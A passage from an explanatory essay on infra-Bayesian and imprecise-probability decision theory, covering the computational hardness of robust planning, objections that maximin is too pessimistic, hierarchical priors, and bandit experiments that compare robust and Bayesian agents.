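where the sum runs over all links. The agent wants this sum to be as large as possible, and it does best at a corner of the cube, where every x_i is 1 or −1 and the sum is four times the number of links cut. With 50 points, the cube has only 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ corners. If the actions formed a ball instead, the agent could maximise the same sum quickly by finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

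A simplex is the set of lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, such as the probabilities of finitely many events, so it is a natural shape for outcomes. Because of its corners, a hypothesis can fix the difference between two nonnegative coordinates while the reward is their sum. The lowest possible sum is then the absolute value of the difference. The agent has to maximise a total of such absolute values, and deciding which differences to make positive is another maximum cut problem. A simplex of actions does not cause this difficulty. The agent can use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, because it only ever needs the actions at the corners, and a simplex has just one more corner than it has dimensions.

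Kosoy's original theory also allows the coefficients of the outcome to depend on the action. With a chain of such equations, a hypothesis can force a coordinate of the outcome to equal a product of three quantities that the agent controls. Maximising the reward then means maximising a cubic function over a ball, which can encode the clique problem of finding k points in a network that are all linked to each other. The equations leave nature only one mean outcome for each action, so the difficulty doesn't come from the game.

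The last case separates learning from planning. The hypothesis is a hidden set U of k points, and the agent acts by naming k points. The outcome assigns every pair of points a number from 0 to 1. Nature must assign 1 to the pairs within U and may choose the other numbers freely. The agent's reward is the average of the numbers for the pairs in the set it named. Planning is trivial because an agent that knows U can name it and be sure to earn 1.

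But suppose that nature takes a network containing a clique of size k and gives the same outcome every round, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 for the rest. This is consistent with U being any such clique, so the agent has to find one to keep its regret low. After one round it has all the information it will ever get, but it lacks a fast way to search. With 100 points and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion sets of 10 points to consider.

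### What NP-hardness means in practice

These results depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, or on a similar one for randomised algorithms. Most computer scientists believe both conjectures, but nobody has proved either. If the relevant conjecture is true, no algorithm is efficient on every problem of the given kind, though one may still be fast on most of the problems that come up. In the cube example, planning is trivial if the network has no loops, because the agent can assign 1 and −1 alternately along the links and cut all of them. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (2026) shows that an algorithm can optimise a quadratic function over a box in polynomial time under more general conditions on which variables interact.

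The proofs also cover only an agent that wants to be almost exactly right. In the cube example with 100 links, Kosoy and Pathak's choice of γ puts the worst-case reward of every action between −1 and −0.99875, so an agent that could accept a loss of 0.00125 per round could choose any action. Rescaling the example would widen the gaps, but the proof still wouldn't cover an agent that accepts a rough approximation.

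A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. Bienstock's theorem holds for each fixed number of constraints, but the exponent in the running time can depend on that number. Kosoy and Pathak give no measured running times. A heuristic that usually finds the highest peak might work better in practice, but the regret bound would then hold only if the heuristic succeeded.

Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether similar methods could give an efficient learner for the more general problems that Appel and Kosoy study, which include robust Markov decision processes whose credal sets the agent must learn.

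## Is worst-case reasoning too pessimistic?

The maximin rule gave sensible results for Troffaes's coin because the agent knew that the chance of heads was between 0.28 and 0.70. Such limits are often hard to justify. Nobody can rule out a stroke in the next few seconds or a meteor coming through the ceiling, so an agent that is honest about its ignorance might need to include distributions that make these disasters likely in its credal set. If the agent's choice makes no difference in a disaster, maximin assigns every option a value of zero, as it did in the union with a disaster hypothesis.

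Even a small difference between the outcomes of two options in a disaster can determine which one a maximin agent chooses. Suppose a day's work is worth 1 if no meteor strikes and 0 if one does, while a day spent saying goodbye to friends is worth 0.1 if no meteor strikes and 0.05 if one does. If the chance of a meteor can be anything from 0 to 1, work has a lower expectation of 0 and goodbyes have one of 0.05, so a maximin agent would say goodbye every day.

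In this case the agent will go to work as long as it knows that the chance of a meteor is below about 0.95. With higher stakes, it needs a much tighter limit. If a precaution means a certain loss of 1 but prevents a possible loss of a billion, a maximin agent takes it unless it can rule out a chance of the larger loss above one in a billion. There are many such remote catastrophes, and the evidence rarely supports so tight a limit. The agent would get more useful advice by using a narrow set of probabilities, but it would be claiming to know something it doesn't.

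More permissive rules have a related problem. Maximality rejects an option only if some rival is better under every distribution, and this rarely happens when the set of distributions is very wide. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?*, which defends imprecise beliefs, accepts that an agent who judges acts by all their distant consequences may then find almost anything permissible. It attributes the problem to judging acts this way, and suggests that the agent choose on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant consequences.

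### Kosoy's reply

Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over its hypotheses assumes the worst only about what it cannot know. For example, one hypothesis might be that the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds is below some small number, with everything else left open. The agent can learn that this hypothesis is a good one and plan accordingly.

The meteor shows how much difference the prior makes. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that no meteor will strike, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that nature may do as it likes. Work is then worth 0.95 and goodbyes are worth

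0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0975,

so the agent goes to work. It might still phone its parents on the way. If the call costs 0.001 on an ordinary day and is worth 0.05 if a meteor strikes, the expected benefit of 0.0025 exceeds the expected cost of about 0.001. This seems a reasonable amount of attention to give to meteors.

The weights now have to prevent excessive caution, as the limits of the credal set did before. If a hypothesis makes the billion-unit loss certain without the precaution, an agent that gives the hypothesis a weight of one in a million will still take the precaution, and so will a precise Bayesian who gives the loss that probability. Infra-Bayesianism limits this effect by keeping rewards between 0 and 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 can never justify giving up more than about 0.001 of expected reward under the others. But a precise Bayesian can adopt a bounded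 utility function too, so this protection doesn't come from the treatment of Knightian uncertainty.

The agent's designer also has to decide which unknowns get weights and which are left to nature. Suppose the agent suspects that the odd bits of a sequence are slightly more likely to be 1 than 0, but its only hypothesis leaves them entirely to nature. It will never risk anything on them. If it also had a hypothesis that the odd bits are more likely to be 1, it could bet on them occasionally and stop if it kept losing. Whether the agent without this second hypothesis is prudent or too pessimistic depends on whether the odd bits are unpredictable, which the designer may not know in advance.

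Kosoy notes that we can treat the whole prior as a single infradistribution, because a weighted mixture of infradistributions is another infradistribution. Her reply therefore shows that infra-Bayesian agents can avoid excessive pessimism, but not that any particular agent does.

Her argument is stronger when she compares the assumptions each approach needs. To plan for an average case, a Bayesian has to put a prior on complete descriptions of the world. She argues that if the agent has limited computing power, such a prior amounts to a dogmatic and false belief that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute. Her agent only has to assume that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties it can use. This is a good reason to weight partial descriptions instead of complete ones, but it doesn't settle how much weight each should have.

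### A prior over chances

Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, argues that a single distribution can represent ignorance if it has several levels. Suppose two soccer teams are about to play. In one case you have often watched them and know they are evenly matched, and in the other you know nothing about either. Most people would give each team a 50% chance in both cases, but the two states of belief differ, as they did for the well-tested coin and the coin nobody had tossed.

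Lassiter's hierarchical model treats the result as depending on uncertain quantities, such as each team's skill. If you know nothing about the teams, their skills may differ greatly in either direction, so the 50% is an average over chances from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If you have seen each team win 15 of 30 matches, the average is still 50%, but the model puts most of its weight on chances much closer to 50%. The two cases therefore differ in the spread of the distribution.

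The same approach works for a coin with an unknown chance of heads. An agent that starts with a uniform distribution over the chance and then sees 150 heads in 300 tosses will be about 95% sure that the chance is between 0.44 and 0.56. The set of all Beta priors suffers from belief inertia here, but an agent that put weights on the priors in the set could shift its belief towards those that predicted the tosses well. Kosoy similarly uses a prior over hypotheses, although each hypothesis can itself be a set.

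The philosopher James Joyce, who defends credal sets, objects that any precise prior commits the agent to a very specific way of learning that its evidence can't justify. Lassiter grants this but thinks nobody can learn without such assumptions. An agent that refuses to adopt a prior until it has a reason to prefer one is like Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay. Walley's model avoids belief inertia only because somebody chooses its parameter s, and Lassiter points out that Joyce's objection applies to that choice too.

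Lassiter also doubts that people's inability to state exact credences shows that they have none. Speakers use relative clauses all the time, but few could say how many they used in their last sentence. Defenders of imprecision can accept this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think even an agent with unlimited computing power and perfect introspection might lack precise beliefs if its evidence were poor.

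A credal set can still do some things that a hierarchical prior can't. Adding levels to a prior doesn't help explain people's choices in Ellsberg's urn problems, because expected utility depends only on the average chance of winning. Lassiter concedes that hierarchical models don't readily explain these choices under standard decision theory, but adds that finding a satisfactory decision rule is also an unsolved problem for credal sets.

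Another difference, which *Should you go with your best guess?* emphasises, is that a set can represent suspended judgement. In one of the paper's examples, someone can't say whether a campaign to pause AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely. They give some weight to an open letter in favour of a pause, and its signatures rise from 34,000 to 40,000. Because they are undecided rather than indifferent, the new signatures need not lead them to favour the campaign.

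But this advantage of credal sets disappears if the agent uses maximin. Suppose the agent can bet on red or on black from an urn where the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6. Each bet pays 1 if it wins, and the red bet pays an extra 0.01 whatever the colour drawn. Red's expected payoff minus black's then ranges from −0.19 to 0.21, so maximality still permits either bet. But a maximin agent chooses red, because its lowest expected payoff is 0.41, compared with 0.40 for black.

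The most important difference for learning is that a hierarchical prior over one fixed chance becomes confident even if no such chance exists. Suppose nature alternates the chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 for 10,000 tosses, and half of them land heads. An agent that started with a uniform prior will be about 95% sure that the chance is between 0.49 and 0.51, although it was never in that range. Adding a level for changing chances would bring back the earlier problem of finding a prior for nature's behaviour. A credal set avoids this problem, though someone still has to choose its limits.

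### An agent that ignores good luck

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a problem with limits of this kind. Each of two actions gives a reward of either 1 or 0. In each round, the environment resets each action's probability of giving 1, choosing between 0.3 and 0.7 for action 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for action 2. The agent is told these ranges but not how the environment chooses within them.

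The robust agent compares 0.3 with 0.4 and always takes action 2, even if action 1 has been rewarded far more often over all previous rounds. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary might make action 1 look attractive and then lower its chance of reward once the agent switched. The experiment therefore tests the decision rule and doesn't involve learning.

They compare this agent with Bayesian agents certain of a single pair of chances at a corner of the permitted region. A Bayesian certain of 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2 always takes action 1. In its worst case, the true chances are 0.3 and 0.8, and it loses 0.5 per round compared with the better action. The robust agent's worst case is the pair 0.7 and 0.4, where it loses 0.3 per round. The robust agent therefore has the lower worst-case regret, but this isn't a demanding test. As Aryal and colleagues say,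 a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted region would also take action 2, since its average chances would be 0.5 and 0.6.

Maximin doesn't minimise this kind of regret, either. An agent that took action 1 with probability 0.375 in each round would have an expected loss of at most 0.1875 per round against the better action, well below 0.3. The robust agent doesn't do this because its guaranteed reward would fall from 0.4 to 0.3625.

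The robust agent's caution is harder to defend over many rounds. An algorithm for adversarial bandits gets nearly as much reward as the best fixed action in hindsight. Since action 2 has an expected reward of at least 0.4 in every round, the algorithm guarantees nearly 0.4 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, its guarantee might be a few hundred below the robust agent's 4,000. But if the chance of reward were 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2 throughout, the algorithm would get several thousand more than the robust agent. The maximin rule still favors the robust agent's policy because it ranks policies only by their guarantees, and the algorithm's is slightly lower.

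### An agent that avoids the better action

In Aryal and colleagues' other experiment, caution can prevent a disaster. One action pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the higher-paying action is a trap that sometimes costs 1,000. The reported losses imply that each run had 100 rounds and that the trap had a 1% chance of causing this loss each time. The trapped action therefore has an expected reward of

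0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3,

which is 9.6 less than the other action's 0.3.

The robust agent has an ordinary prior over which action pays more, but assigns no probabilities to the world being safe or risky. Once it has worked out which action pays more, it avoids that action. A greedy Bayesian, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, starts with a definite probability that the world is risky.

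| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Robust | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The median regret of 9.6 is the expected loss from trying the trapped action once. The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept taking it, typically more than 60 times. An agent that took the trapped action in all 100 rounds would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, so the Bayesian's risk was close to the maximum. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and takes the best action under it. With the wrong prior, this hardly helped. The median regret was 595.2 and the catastrophe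 rate was 64.5%.

These results depend almost entirely on the Bayesian's prior. With the right prior, it did exactly as well as the robust agent in mostly risky worlds, and far better in mostly safe ones. The wrong prior was also an extreme one. In a single round, if α is the probability of a risky world, the higher-paying action has the higher expected reward only if

0.4(1 − α) > 9.6α,

which means that α must be below 4%. A Bayesian that started with a prior of 10% or 50% would therefore have begun cautiously too, but Aryal and colleagues report no prior between 1% and 99%. The experiment shows that a robust agent can avoid the consequences of a very bad prior. It doesn't show that a Bayesian who is merely unsure would make the same mistake.

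The regret figures also depend on the benchmark, which is an agent that knows whether the world is safe and which action has the higher reward. In a safe world, the robust agent gets 0.4 less per round than this benchmark, which explains the regret of 39.6. But it couldn't have known that the world was safe. Even 100 harmless tries of the higher-reward action would have been weak evidence of safety, since a trap has a 37% chance of staying hidden that long. The robust agent would have almost no regret against the value of the game, which is the 0.3 per round it could guarantee if it knew which action had the higher reward, because that benchmark doesn't count the reward lost through caution.

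Medians don't reflect rare disasters, so they might exaggerate the Bayesian's advantage in mostly safe worlds. Suppose an agent takes the higher-paying action until the first catastrophe and then stops. In a risky world, it would take that action about 63 times and lose about 609 on average. If 1% of worlds are risky, its average loss across all worlds is about 6 per run, compared with nearly 40 for an agent that always avoids the action. This bold policy is therefore clearly better by the mean as well as the median.

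The robust agent's success also depended on knowing where a trap might be. Suppose its set also included worlds in which the *lower*-paying action was the trap. The expected reward could then be as low as −9.7 for that action and still as low as −9.3 for the higher-paying one. If the agent had to name one action, it would choose the higher-paying one. If it could randomise, it would toss a coin and guarantee an expected reward of only −4.5. An agent that admitted more ignorance would therefore lose the caution that protected it in the experiment. This is a small example of the original objection. A prior over the hypotheses would help only if the agent had reason to think one kind of trap was more likely than the other.

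### When is caution worth its price?

For a single choice like this one, let G be what the cautious action gives up if there is no trap, and L what it saves on average if there is one. Caution has the higher expected reward if the probability of a trap is above

G / (G + L).

With G = 0.4 and L = 9.6, the threshold is 4%. Over a run of 100 rounds, it is closer to 6%, because a bold agent can stop after its first catastrophe.

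If the evidence puts the probability of a trap clearly above or below the threshold, a maximin agent and a precise Bayesian make the same choice. For example, a maximin agent that knew that at most 3% of worlds were risky would value the higher-reward action at 0.4 and the other at 0.3, so it would choose the higher-reward action. The robust agent in the experiment was cautious even when only 1% of worlds were risky because it gave no weights to safe and risky worlds, which has the same effect as letting the probability of a trap range from 0 to 1.

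Maximin and minimax regret can disagree when the range includes the threshold. If the probability is between 1% and 10%, caution lowers expected reward by at most 0.3 per round and could raise it by 0.6, so it is reasonable insurance. If the range is 0 to 5%, caution could lower expected reward by 0.4 and raise it by at most 0.1. Maximin still recommends caution, because it compares only the worst case of each action and ignores how much the agent gives up elsewhere. Minimax regret would favour the bolder action. An agent has little reason to follow maximin here unless something makes the top of the range especially plausible, such as an opponent who chooses the world after learning the agent's policy.

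An agent that passes through many worlds and finds out afterwards which were risky can estimate how common traps are, so its range of probabilities may narrow. It may be willing to accept the losses from caution only until it has enough data. Past runs help less, and the case for continued caution is stronger, if the first catastrophe would end the agent's chances to learn or if nature can change the frequency of traps at will. The forum post *Should you go with your best guess?* makes the related point that average results on toy problems can't determine which beliefs are rational, because someone must first decide which toy problems resemble the real ones. In the trap experiment, the experimenters chose the share of risky worlds, and the robust agent looks wise when that share is 99% and wasteful when it is 1%.
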